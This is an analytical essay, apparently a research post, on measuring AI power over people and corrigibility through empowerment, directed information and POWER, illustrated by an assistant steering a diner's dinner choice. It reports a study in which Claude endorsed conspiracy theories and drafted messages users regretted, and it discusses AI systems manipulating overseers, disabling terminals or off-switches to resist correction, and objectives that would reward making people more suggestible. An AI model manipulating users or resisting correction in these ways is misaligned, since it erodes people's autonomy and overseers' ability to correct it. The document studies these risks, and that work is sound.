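| Kind of distortion | Severe potential (share of conversations) | Signs that it happened (share of conversations) |
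|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes moderate as well as severe potential, so it isn't a subset of the one before it. The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

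Some of the cases closely resemble the two models of the influenced diner. One group of users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their conduct had changed but their values hadn't, which is the kind of loss the goal-attainment measure records. Another group came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some of them cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result, and most kept believing the theories.

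The missing figure for value judgments matters most for malleable goals. The method could detect a distorted judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values have changed has no reason to complain, because she now agrees with the judgment. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the absence of detected cases as evidence that none occurred. They compare the situation to that of people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise it only years later.

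Users' ratings also don't help much in telling whether they have lost power. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where the signs of harm concerned value judgments or actions, and those signs often included regret. If an assistant's influence also changes what someone approves of, her approval is poor evidence that she has kept her power.

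In the rated sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers couldn't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

The study is also limited to one company's product, and it analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't follow a user over weeks. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people rated below severe.

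The Claude transcripts also had no comparison group like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The transcripts don't show what a user would have believed or wanted without the conversation, so the rates don't measure how many people Claude changed.

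## Whether one side's gain equals the other's loss

People often think of power as a fixed quantity, like seats in a parliament, where one party can gain a seat only if another loses one. If power over the diner worked that way, the assistant could gain a bit only if she lost one, and a measure that showed the gain without the loss would be wrong.

In the dinner example, the two sides' scores aren't shares of a fixed total. When the person is malleable, the assistant has 1 bit of power over the final pair of dish and taste, and she has 2 bits if the assistant stays silent. These add up to 3 bits, but the pair has only four possible values, so it can hold at most 2. Each side also has 1 bit over the dish, which can hold only 1.

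The totals are too high because each agent's score assumes the other's behaviour is fixed, and the two assumptions can't both be true at once. If two people share an account with £100 in it, each could spend £100, but they can't spend £200 between them.

### Two senders and one outcome

Information theorists have a model for this situation, the multiple-access channel, in which several senders transmit to one receiver. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, applied it to agents that act on the same environment. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two agents' actions and $Y$ is the outcome, the amounts of information $R_1$ and $R_2$ that they can send must satisfy

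$$R_1 \le I(X_1;Y\mid X_2), \qquad R_2 \le I(X_2;Y\mid X_1), \qquad R_1+R_2 \le I(X_1,X_2;Y).$$

Each agent's own limit assumes that the receiver already knows what the other agent did. The limit on the two agents' sum can be much lower than their separate limits added up.

Two people's combined control can be less than the sum of their individual limits, as with a staircase light that has a switch at each end. Either person can set the light as they like if they know the position of the other switch, so each person's own limit is 1 bit. But the light is only on or off, so together they can't control more than 1 bit. If they had a lamp each, they could control 2 bits together, and neither would take any control from the other.

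In most situations, one agent's power partly limits the other's. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a line of tiles. Each could step left, step right or stay, but they couldn't occupy the same tile. When the agents started with two tiles between them, their actions together carried 3.17 bits, twice as much as one agent has with three free moves. With one tile between them the figure was 2.92 bits, and when they were touching it was 2.5. So whether one agent's power limits another's depends on how much their actions collide.

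Those figures assume that the agents act independently, and coordination can raise the limit. Suppose two committee members each raise a hand or don't, and the minutes record only the number of hands. Independent votes produce at most 1.5 bits, with exactly one hand raised half the time. Members who coordinate can make zero, one and two hands equally likely, which gives a joint capacity of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues searched about 1.5 million small channels and found none in which coordination more than doubled the limit, but they didn't prove that none exists.

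For the malleable diner, the joint capacity over dish and taste is 2 bits. If she orders freely, the assistant can send at most 1 bit, through her taste, and she can send at most 2. If the assistant names a dish every evening, they have 1 bit each. If it stays silent, she has 2 bits and it has none. If it speaks on alternate evenings, on a schedule she knows, it has 0.5 bits and she has 1.5. So the assistant's gain over her taste equals her loss.

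But that compares different assistants with the same malleable person. The total changes if we compare a malleable person with a firm one. A firm diner and her assistant have 1 bit between them over the pair, all of it hers. Making her malleable raises the total to 2 bits. If the assistant takes the whole of the new bit, she still has exactly what she had when she was firm. Correct accounting removes the impossible 3 bits, but the assistant still gains without anyone losing.

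### Dividing the dish

The dish holds 1 bit whether or not the diner is malleable, so a fixed stock describes it better. But the multiple-access model needs adjusting, because in Capdepuy and colleagues' version the agents act at the same time, and their actions match only if they share information beforehand. Here the diner orders after the assistant has spoken, and the assistant can affect dinner only through her order.

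One could adjust the model by treating her plan as her action. She might plan to order A whatever the assistant says, to order B whatever it says, or to order whichever one it names. The bit is then counted only once, as the assistant's if she always follows it and as hers if she always decides for herself.

When she does some of each, the split between her and the assistant depends on whose contribution we count first. Suppose that on a random half of evenings she orders what the assistant names, and on the rest she picks A or B herself equally often. The assistant names each dish half the time. Its message then matches the dish three times in four, so the message alone gives about 0.19 bits of information about dinner, and learning her plan adds the other 0.81. If we begin with her plan instead, it gives 0.5 bits, because it settles dinner on the evenings when she decides for herself, and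 learning the message adds the other 0.5.

| Whose contribution we count first | Assistant's share (bits) | Diner's share (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| The diner's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Both divisions add up to the whole bit, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. The total is therefore fixed, but each side's share is partly a matter of convention. This is a more precise form of Lukes's point that it can be pointless to ask which of two people made the difference.

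Adding up people's separate scores is still common because the scores are easy to compute. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this approach on layouts in which an assistant that raised its user's empowerment lowered a bystander's. The paper's "joint empowerment" is the sum of the two people's separate scores, not their joint capacity. In 106 such layouts, an assistant that maximised the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the others. Across all the layouts, it increased the bystander's reward and reduced the user's.

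That is a reasonable result for people moving around a grid, where the sum discourages an assistant from blocking one person to help another. The same objective could go wrong if the people could influence each other. Suppose a diner and her friend both have scores that cover the diner's dinner. The scores add up to 1 bit if she ignores her friend's advice, and 2 bits if she always comes to like what the friend recommends. An assistant that maximised the sum would have a reason to make her more suggestible.

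Another approach gives each agent a separate outcome to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses an interference channel, in which each agent sends information to its own future state and the other agents' actions arrive as noise. When the researchers joined two simulated agents by a tendon, a stronger agent came to dominate a weaker one, while agents of similar strength cooperated. How much one agent lost depended on how tightly the tendon linked them. This model can show that a persuader has lowered someone's control over her own state, but it doesn't count that influence as part of the persuader's power, because each score measures only an agent's control over itself. The researchers leave influence over others to future work.

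### Measuring the flow in each direction

So far, the assistant has spoken once and the diner has ordered once. Over a longer exchange, the assistant can also respond to her. Ordinary mutual information can't distinguish the assistant's influence on her from her influence on the assistant. If the assistant's messages always match her orders, she may be following the assistant, or the assistant may be repeating what she ordered the day before.

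Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two by respecting the order of events. Let $M_1, \dots, M_n$ be the assistant's messages on successive evenings and $D_1, \dots, D_n$ the diner's orders. The information that flows from the messages to the orders is

$$I(M_{1:n} \to D_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(M_{1:i}; D_i \mid D_{1:i-1}).$$

For each evening, the formula takes what all the messages so far reveal about tonight's order, beyond what her earlier orders already reveal. The flow in the other direction works the same way, except that tonight's message can depend only on orders from earlier evenings:

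$$I(D_{1:n} \hookrightarrow M_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(D_{1:i-1}; M_i \mid M_{1:i-1}).$$

In 2005, Massey and a co-author proved a conservation law for these quantities:

$$I(M_{1:n};D_{1:n}) = I(M_{1:n} \to D_{1:n}) + I(D_{1:n} \hookrightarrow M_{1:n}).$$

The information flowing in the two directions adds up to exactly the information that the two sequences share. Abel and colleagues generalise this law to any stretch of the messages and any stretch of the orders, even if the two stretches start at different times or differ in length.

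Four patterns of behaviour over two evenings show what the law does and doesn't determine. In each, anyone who chooses freely picks A or B with equal probability.

| Over two evenings | Assistant to diner (bits) | Diner to assistant (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant chooses freely and she orders what it names | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| She chooses freely, and on the second evening the assistant names what she ordered on the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
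| Both choose freely on the first evening, and each copies the other's first choice on the second | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The assistant chooses freely and she always orders A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column varies between 0 and 2, so the word "conservation" could mislead here. Under the law, the shared information always equals the sum of two flows, but that sum can be large, small or zero. The total energy in a closed system, by contrast, stays constant.

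### Plasticity and empowerment as one quantity

Abel and colleagues can equate an agent's plasticity with its environment's empowerment because both are measured as directed information. Empowerment is the flow from an agent's actions to its observations, and plasticity is the flow from its observations to its actions. In an exchange between two parties, each one's actions are what the other observes, so the diner's plasticity equals the assistant's empowerment over her, term by term.

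The assistant's influence over a person and her susceptibility to that influence measure the same flow of information. When both rise by one bit, nothing has passed from her to the assistant, and her increased susceptibility is not a loss that offsets the assistant's gain.

In Abel and colleagues' poker example, Alice and Bob play against each other, and a player with more chips can place more kinds of bet. If Alice wins chips from Bob, she becomes more empowered, and Bob becomes potentially more plastic, because she has more ways to affect what he does. Bob also loses empowerment, because the number of chips on the table is fixed and her win leaves him with fewer. If Alice's extra chips had come from her own pocket, his choice of bets wouldn't have shrunk.

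The person's own plasticity and her own empowerment are separate quantities, and these do limit each other. Abel and colleagues prove that over the same stretch of actions and observations, the two can't add up to more than a fixed amount. The limit comes from how much the exchange can hold, so the sum is at most the smaller of the entropy of her actions and the entropy of her observations. (Their formula for the limit measures a stretch by subtracting its first step from its last, which would give zero for a single exchange. The entropies in their proof avoid this problem.)

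Over two evenings, the diner's orders hold at most 2 bits. If she follows the assistant completely, her plasticity is 2 bits and she has no influence on what it says. Her plasticity caps her influence at zero, but this lowers her influence only if she had some before. If a diner who always ordered A began to follow the assistant, she would move from the bottom row of the table to the top one, where the assistant gains 2 bits and her influence stays at zero. Moving from the second row to the third gives the assistant 1 bit and also leaves her influence unchanged.

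The limit can also rise. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, states the limit without time steps. If everything that passes between an agent and its surroundings goes through an interface that can hold $b$ bits, the flows in and out add up to at most $b$. A person who can only press "yes" or "no" ten times has at most 10 bits to divide between following the assistant and steering it, however much the assistant writes. If she can type whole sentences, she can do much more of both. Csaky suggests widening the interface or separating its two directions when the limit becomes a problem.

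The limit also holds only when both scores assume the same behavior from the two parties. Suppose we score the assistant against a diner who always follows it, and find that it could send 2 bits over two evenings. Then we score the diner against an assistant that repeats her last order, and find that she could send 1 bit. The sum is 3 bits, in an exchange that can carry only 2. Each capacity was computed with a different partner, so the two can't be added, just as the scores at the start of this section couldn't be.

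### The kitchen outside the exchange

In the two-party version of the dinner, the diner's order is only a signal to the assistant, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens when the order reaches the kitchen. A diner who follows the assistant every evening has no influence on what it says next, but she could still order the other dish. Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent has zero empowerment exactly when its environment has zero plasticity. If the assistant never responds to her orders, she has no power over it, whether or not she has power over dinner.

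A modeller can include the kitchen by treating it and the assistant together as the diner's environment. She then observes a message before she orders and a dish afterwards. Her order holds at most 1 bit, which the conservation law divides between the information the message gives about her order and the information the order adds about the dish. The diner who follows the assistant half the time has 0.19 bits of plasticity and 0.81 bits of influence on her dinner. One who always follows it has 1 bit of plasticity and no influence, and one who varies her orders for her own reasons has no plasticity and 1 bit of influence.

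This is the closest the theorem comes to supporting the idea of a fixed stock. As long as her orders vary equally, each bit the assistant takes is a bit she no longer adds. But these figures measure exercised control, so they have the same problems with settled tastes and with influence that never varies. Abel and colleagues note that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment.

Treating the assistant and the kitchen as one environment also merges their influence on the diner. Her plasticity then includes her responses to everything she observes, such as the price of each dish, the smell from the next table and the weather. High plasticity shows that something outside her shapes her orders, but she may still be hard to persuade. To isolate the assistant's influence, the modeller would need to measure the information flow from its messages alone.

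### Good teachers and traffic lights

Like empowerment, plasticity doesn't depend on whether an influence is good for the person. A pupil whose actions respond equally closely to a good teacher and to a swindler is equally plastic with both. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a proposal for research on artificial agents, notes that high plasticity can reflect useful adaptation. Abel and colleagues similarly observe that an agent with too little plasticity can't adapt.

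Plasticity also differs from having malleable goals. A driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones has high plasticity because her actions depend on what she sees, but the lights don't change where she wants to go. *Artificial Agency Program* recommends reporting plasticity alongside a separate measure of how much the agent has changed, such as the size of its parameter updates. For a person, the nearest equivalent would be a measure of the information flowing into her preference variable.

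Abel and colleagues also illustrate the limit with a mouse that walks through a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has the most to respond to and the least control. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The mouse can visit both ends in turn, so the limit applies only to plasticity and empowerment over the same period. A student who takes a course for a year and then uses what she learned is very plastic first and very powerful later.

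*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, from September 2026, adds a method for finding the behaviour that makes an agent as plastic as possible. A Bellman equation values each situation by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Lucas and Precup define the reward as the information that the agent's next action carries about the state it has just reached, given its previous state and action. They prove that applying the equation repeatedly leads to a unique solution, which the agent can achieve without acting at random.

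One test of the method used a small environment with two states and two actions, where the agent's actions matter in only one state. The most plastic behaviour reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and 0 bits of empowerment. In a larger environment with two rooms, the agent went to the room where every action led to a random place and avoided the room where it could choose where to go.

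Lucas and Precup measure the information that flows under the agent's actual behaviour, which is the control it exercises. The zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a person has to give up power to be influenced. Like the diner who orders whatever the assistant names, the agent could still have changed what happened next by acting differently.

The noisy room is more informative about plasticity as a goal, because an agent that maximises plasticity seeks out things to respond to. Random noise meets that goal as well as a lesson does. So the diner wouldn't generally want to increase or reduce her plasticity, which equals the assistant's power over her. Lucas and Precup call their work preliminary and report that policies with equal value under their equation can differ in total plasticity, so the equation doesn't exactly match the definition by Abel and colleagues.

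### POWER when players have opposing goals

The results about information don't depend on people's goals, so they can't show when two people's interests conflict. POWER can, because it averages over goals. Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to several players in a 2021 write-up of work supervised by Alex Turner, one of the measure's inventors.

He uses a Bayesian game, in which each player first receives a "type" that determines which outcomes she values. The players know the probabilities of the types, but each knows only her own. They then choose actions at the same time. If $\sigma$ describes how every player behaves for each type, player $i$'s POWER is

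$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right],$$

where $t_i$ is her type, $a_i$ is her action, $\sigma_{-i}$ is how the other players behave, and $f_i$ is the reward she can expect. In words, it is the best she could do on average, given how everyone else plays.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number $c$ whatever happens. Chess is an example, if a draw counts as a win for one side. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only when every player is already responding as well as possible to the others (a Nash equilibrium). This is because the best a player could get is at least what she does get, and what the players do get always adds up to $c$. Any excess over $c$ is the total of what each player could have gained by responding better to the others.

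Two beginners at chess can both have a lot of POWER, because either could win by finding the right replies to the other's weak moves. When both play perfectly, their POWER adds up to the constant. Stavrianos concedes that it seems strange for players' total POWER to fall as they get better, but concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents grow more capable, because they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit.

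Suppose the diner wants to eat A and the assistant wants her to eat B, perhaps because the kitchen pays it to sell B. If she eats A, she gets a reward of 1 and the assistant gets 0. If she eats B, the rewards are reversed, so they always add up to 1.

| How the two behave | Assistant's POWER | Diner's POWER | Sum | What each one gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant names B and she orders what it names | 1 | 1 | 2 | Assistant 1, diner 0 |
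| The assistant names B and she orders A whatever it says | 0 | 1 | 1 | Assistant 0, diner 1 |

The assistant gains a full unit of POWER when the human becomes suggestible, and the human loses none, even though their interests are completely opposed. As with empowerment, a player's score doesn't depend on their own behaviour, so a change in how the human responds to the assistant can affect only the assistant's score.

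The missing loss appears in the theorem's sum, which exceeds 1 by exactly the amount that she could have had and didn't claim. In a constant-sum game, a modeller could therefore detect that someone had been influenced against her interests by checking whether the players' POWER added up to more than the constant. The check wouldn't show who made the mistake or whether persuasion caused it.

### Whether persuasion is ever constant-sum

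Constant-sum games between a persuader and the person it persuades are probably rare. *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that the game-theoretic term applies to utilities, which measure how much each outcome matters to each player, although people often call a theft or an election zero-sum because it only moves money or power from one person to another. If a fraudster talks a pensioner out of £1,000, the total amount of money stays the same, but the loss may matter far more to her than the gain does to him.

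When interests are opposed and both sides know it, persuasion should stop working. Anything the assistant gains by speaking would come at the diner's expense, and she can always order as if it had said nothing, so in equilibrium it gains nothing. A persuader that succeeds must rely on a shared interest, on the person's ignorance of its motives, or on her failure to act on what she knows. People who are tired, lonely or in a hurry could easily fail to act on what they know.

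Changing someone's goals is a further difficulty because the theorem fixes each player's type at the start of the game. Suppose the assistant gets the diner to like B, and she eats it and enjoys it. If we judge by the taste she started with, the assistant gets 1 and she gets 0. If we judge by the taste she ended with, both get 1, for a total of 2. If she had kept her taste for A and eaten A, the total would have been 1. So the game is constant-sum only if we judge by her first taste, even though the assistant says and does the same things either way.

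The clearest constant-sum cases are between rival persuaders. If one advertiser earns a fixed fee when the diner eats A and another earns the same fee when she eats B, one's gain equals the other's loss, at least before advertising costs. Two candidates who care only about winning the same seat are in a similar position. The persuaders compete for a person's choice, but that person isn't a player in these games, so the sum leaves out whatever she gains or loses.

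At the opposite extreme, players have identical rewards. If a teacher and a pupil both want the pupil to pass an exam, the teacher's ability to change how he studies helps them both. A follow-up to Stavrianos's work, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats common rewards and constant-sum rewards as the two limiting cases, and finds that POWER isn't scarce when rewards are common. It hypothesizes that scarcity depends on how closely the players' goals agree, but doesn't settle how to measure that agreement. If the hypothesis is right, how much the diner could lose by being malleable depends on what the assistant wants from her, and neither side's bits measure that.

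## The same measure when people reshape an AI system

Developers change AI systems far more drastically than any assistant changes a diner, by retraining them, rewriting their instructions and switching them off. Many safety researchers want AI systems to accept such changes, and call a system corrigible if it does. Alex Turner, who helped invent POWER, proposed a way to measure one part of corrigibility in a 2021 post, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. His measure is a form of empowerment, and it counts an AI system's malleability as control for the person who can change it. Anyone who accepts this must also decide how to treat the reverse case, in which the AI system changes the person.

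### How the measure works

Turner describes a game with two players, a person and an AI system. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action in every state, so with four actions and three states there are $4^3 = 64$ possible policies. At each step both players act, and their actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state.

Turner then adds a function $f$ that can change the players' policies. It takes a player's current policy, the state $s_t$ and both players' actions, $a^H$ and $a^{AI}$, and returns the policy that the player will follow next:

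$$\pi^{AI}_{t+1} = f(\pi^{AI}_t, s_t, a^H, a^{AI}), \qquad \pi^{H}_{t+1} = f(\pi^{H}_t, s_t, a^H, a^{AI}).$$

Neither player controls $f$. It describes how the world works, for instance that typing at a certain terminal rewrites the AI system's software. It applies to both players, so the AI system's actions can also rewrite the person's policy.

The score from time $t$ to a later time $n$ is

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I\left(\pi^{H}_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t, \pi^{AI}_t\right).$$

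To compute this measure, a modeller fixes the present state and the AI system's present policy. The modeller then draws the person's policy at random from $\Pi^{\text{human}}$, the set of policies the person could think of and follow, and runs the game until time $n$. The score is the channel capacity from the person's policy to the system's policy at time $n$, so it is $\log_2 k$ if the person can install any of $k$ policies with certainty.

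The measure compares policies, not actions. Suppose an AI system follows the rule of jumping left when a person jumps left and right when she jumps right. She controls every jump, but the rule never changes, so her score is 0 bits. She would score 1 bit if she could choose between that rule and its opposite.

Turner started with an AI system that can move among three places, A, B and C, or disable its own correction. If it doesn't disable correction, it receives a new policy that takes it to A. He wanted a measure that would rate the system as more corrigible if people could also send it to B. The formula does this when the person has a choice. If she can either leave the system alone or send it to A, she has 1 bit, and adding the option of B raises this to about 1.58. But if the correction to A happens whatever she does, she has 0 bits, the same as if the system had disabled it. A system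 that accepts every correction can therefore score zero, because the formula measures her control over the correction.

### Painting a wall

In Turner's main example, a person and an AI system each try to control whether some walls are blue or red. The person can also use a terminal to give the system any policy she likes. The system can disable the terminal, persuade her, force a colour, or try to manipulate her, with some chance of success. If the manipulation succeeds, it sets the colour and cancels any change she was making to the system's policy.

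Suppose she can either leave the system's policy alone or install one particular replacement. Each turn, manipulation has a fixed chance of cancelling the installation, but once the new policy is installed, it stays. The figures come from the same calculation as for the diner whose efforts to like B sometimes failed.

| Chance that an attempt fails | Bits after one turn | Bits after three turns |
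|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Forcing a colour has the same effect as manipulation that always works, so it gives the bottom row. Persuasion leaves the score unchanged, because Turner assumes she has policies available that ignore it.

He separates persuasion from manipulation by asking whether her choice still depends on what she wants. If she buys red shoes when she likes red and blue shoes when she likes blue, an argument that affected her purchase was persuasion. If she buys red shoes whichever color she likes, somebody has manipulated her. The diner who wants B and the one who orders B out of embarrassment differ in the same way. The test doesn't cover someone who was made to like red, because her purchase then matches her goal.

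### Objections to the measure

Turner himself lists several faults in the measure. The score would be just as high if the system installed the opposite of whatever policy the person specified. It would also be high if the system killed her just before changing its policy as she had asked. He concludes that the measure captures only part of corrigibility and isn't safe for a capable AI system to maximise.

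A commenter who posts as tailcalled thought the first of these faults was worse than Turner suggested. To stay free to offer more changes later, a system maximising the score would begin by letting people change what it does in situations that never arise. This could raise the score a lot. If the system has four actions, each extra state in which people can set its action adds 2 bits, so ten states that it will never visit add 20 bits.

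The maximum also ranges over policies that the person would never follow. The system could offer her complete control only if she first did something horrible, and the formula would still count that control as hers. Turner meant the set of accessible policies to exclude unrealistic cases, but tailcalled doubted that anyone could say which policies are reasonable. Suppose a person is locked in a box with a computer that lets her reprogram the AI system in any way once she enters a password. In one sense she needs only to type a few characters to have enormous influence, so a modeller has to decide whether typing the right ones counts as a policy she has. The example of the lottery ticket buyer raised the same difficulty for POWER.

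There is also no obvious choice of $n$, and the table above shows that the choice matters. tailcalled asked whether a designer should fix one time or add up the scores for all of them. Turner replied that the points were good but that he was describing something to measure, not proposing a way to make AI systems corrigible. His reply answers the objections about maximising the score, but it doesn't resolve the password case, since even someone who only wants to measure control has to decide whether the person in the box has any control.

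Another commenter pointed out that there may be far more bad policies than good ones, and imagined $10^{30}$ good and $10^{50}$ bad. A system in which a person can install any of the good policies but none of the bad ones scores about 100 bits, and one in which they can install any of the bad policies but none of the good ones scores about 166. The second system counts as much more corrigible, although almost everyone would rather be in charge of the first. The commenter suggested weighting the changes by how much people would want them, and replacing the fixed set of accessible policies by accounting for how hard each one is to find and adopt. Either change would move the measure away from counting options.

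### Exchanging the players

These objections concern how well the formula measures a person's control over an AI system. They don't depend on which player is the person. Exchanging the two gives

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{AI}})} I\left(\pi^{AI}_t;\, \pi^{H}_n \mid s_t, \pi^{H}_t\right),$$

which measures how much the AI system can change the person's later policy. Turner doesn't define this quantity, but his game already contains everything needed to compute it, because $f$ applies to her as well.

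Suppose the dinner assistant can follow a policy of always praising A or always praising B, and the diner adopts a policy of ordering whichever dish it praised. The assistant then has 1 bit of power, or none if she is firm. An operator who can set the assistant to praise either dish also has 1 bit, or none if somebody has locked the setting. The table of failed attempts applies to the diner too. If she shrugs off half of the assistant's attempts, it has 0.32 bits after one evening and 0.72 after three. If an AI system resisted its developers this often, safety researchers would call it dangerously incorrigible, but most people would think the diner was showing some strength of mind.

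The argument from symmetry runs as follows:

1. A person who can change an AI system's policy has a kind of control over it, and the formula measures how much.
2. The formula treats the two players alike.
3. So an AI system that can change a person's policy has the same kind of control over her, unless some relevant difference between the cases is missing from the formula.

Someone could reject the first premise and say that the formula measures only a channel, which falls short of control. That position is consistent, but anyone who takes it must give up the claim that a person gains anything measurable when an AI system becomes easier to correct. Abel and colleagues' identity between plasticity and empowerment makes the same objection and reply possible for any pair of agents.

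The modeller can also hide the symmetry by describing the two players differently. The diner, like the jumping system, could be described as following one fixed rule, "order whatever it praises". The assistant would then have 0 bits under the exchanged formula, although the diner would order the same dinners. Likewise, an AI system that obeys each new instruction could be described as having one fixed policy, so its user would have 0 bits over that policy while controlling everything the system does. If the modeller treats obedience as a fixed rule for the person but as a change of policy for the machine, the resulting difference comes only from the description.

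### Looking for a difference

Consent is a natural candidate. The formula gives the assistant the same bit whether the diner asked for help enjoying vegetables or has no idea that the assistant is influencing her. Consent also doesn't explain why reshaping an AI system should be more acceptable, since developers don't generally ask a system's permission to retrain it. If a system said it agreed, its agreement might be a product of earlier training. Someone who thinks the system's consent is irrelevant probably believes that people matter morally in a way that AI systems don't, which is a reason separate from consent.

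The two cases may differ instead in whose interests count. People usually want AI systems to be correctable, or corrigible, for the sake of human beings, while an assistant that reshapes a diner may be serving a restaurant. But corrigibility neither guarantees benefit nor is necessary for it, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves with two small examples. In one, an AI system truthfully tells its overseer what it plans, waits for permission and would stop if told to. This makes it fully corrigible, but it does harm because acting is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the overseer always gives permission. In the other, the system isn't corrigible at all, since it says nothing and disables its off-switch, but it does good because its action is worth slightly more than stopping.

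The overseer in the harmful case has 1 bit of capacity over whether the system acts, although an overseer who always says yes uses none of it. In the beneficial case the overseer has 0 bits. The capacity is also the same whoever is at the terminal, so knowing that someone has control over an AI system doesn't show that the control will benefit anyone. The same holds for an assistant's control over a diner. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses a related complaint, that an AI system which doesn't resist attempts to make it evil is easy to make evil, but still defends corrigibility because developers need to be able to correct mistakes.

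Responsibility separates the cases better. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI system to an employee who doesn't change in response to criticism and causes the company a lot of trouble. An employer that has to answer for an employee's mistakes has a good reason to want to correct them, and so does a developer that has to answer for an AI system. An assistant doesn't normally have this reason, because it doesn't answer for what the diner eats. But responsibility bears on who ought to have control. If a new law made the developer liable for the system's mistakes, the developer would have more reason to correct the system, but the developer's power in bits would stay the same.

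Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concerns reversibility in the sense of whether people can undo what an AI system has done. It defines perfect corrigibility as a supervisor's ability to change the system's policy to any other. Suppose the system spends $t$ steps only in places from which it can certainly return to its starting point within $k$ steps. A supervisor can then correct it and send it back, so the worst outcome is a delay of $t + k$ steps. If every step under the right policy is worth 1, every other step is worth 0 and the discount rate is 0.99, a ten-step delay loses about 9.6% of the achievable value. Without a guarantee of this kind, the system may do something irreparable before anyone corrects it.

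The other meaning is whether the influenced party can undo the change in itself. Computing the score for several values of $n$ shows whether a change lasts. If the assistant creates a taste tonight that disappears by next week, the assistant scores 1 bit tonight and 0 bits next week. But the formula takes the influenced party's starting policy as given, so it can't show whether that party could have acted differently. A taste that fades by itself scores the same as one the diner gets rid of on purpose, and a taste she could drop but never does scores the same as one she can't drop.

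This kind of reversibility would also favour the diner's case over the AI system's, because she can often talk herself out of a new taste, while an AI system generally can't undo its own retraining. A developer can restore an earlier version from a saved copy, but that gives the developer further control.

### Writing the difference into the definition

Other definitions of corrigibility treat the two sides differently from the start. The 2015 paper that introduced the term requires a system to cooperate with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", as quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The creators decide what counts as a correction, and the definition gives nobody a matching right over them. The 2015 paper also says that the system must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, as quoted by Max Harms, who has since made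 his own corrigibility proposal.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. It defines a variant, shutdown instructability, and shows that this variant implies that people keep their autonomy and that the system avoids harming its user. This approach avoids the awkward consequence of the symmetry only because it has a standard for inappropriate influence, which the number of bits can't supply. A commenter on Turner's post raised the same problem about his wall example, where manipulation is simply a labelled action. In real conversations, somebody has to say which influences are manipulation, and a system can freely use any they leave out.

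*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes people request through designated channels. A similar rule for people would distinguish the diner who asked for help with vegetables from the one who didn't. The remaining difference is that a diner chooses which influences on her taste to invite, while developers choose an AI system's channels.

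## Which goals the measure should hold fixed

In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defined political liberty as the area within which someone can do what he wants. He later corrected this, writing that if freedom depended on satisfied desires, "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them" (quoted in Mises Daily). A ruler could then free his subjects by conditioning them to stop wanting whatever he forbade. *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty* (Carter and Huseynli, 2026) points out that Berlin ascribed something like this view to St Ambrose, Epictetus and Kant, though he was thinking more of a wise person's independence than of getting rid of desires.

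Power raises the same problem. If we rate the diner's power by how reliably she gets what she wants, we can increase it by changing what she wants. To say that she has lost power, we need to specify the goals we are judging by, which are called the baseline goals.

### One dinner and four baselines

Suppose the kitchen fills an order for A 90% of the time and an order for B 50% of the time, and a failed order means no dinner. The diner wants B. The assistant persuades her to want A, and she orders what she wants.

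| Baseline goals | Score before | Score after | What an AI system maximising the score would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present goals | 0.5 | 0.9 | Make people want what is easy to get |
| Her original goal | 0.5 | 0 | Keep old goals in place |
| All possible goals, weighted equally | 0.7 | 0.7 | Not care which goals people have |
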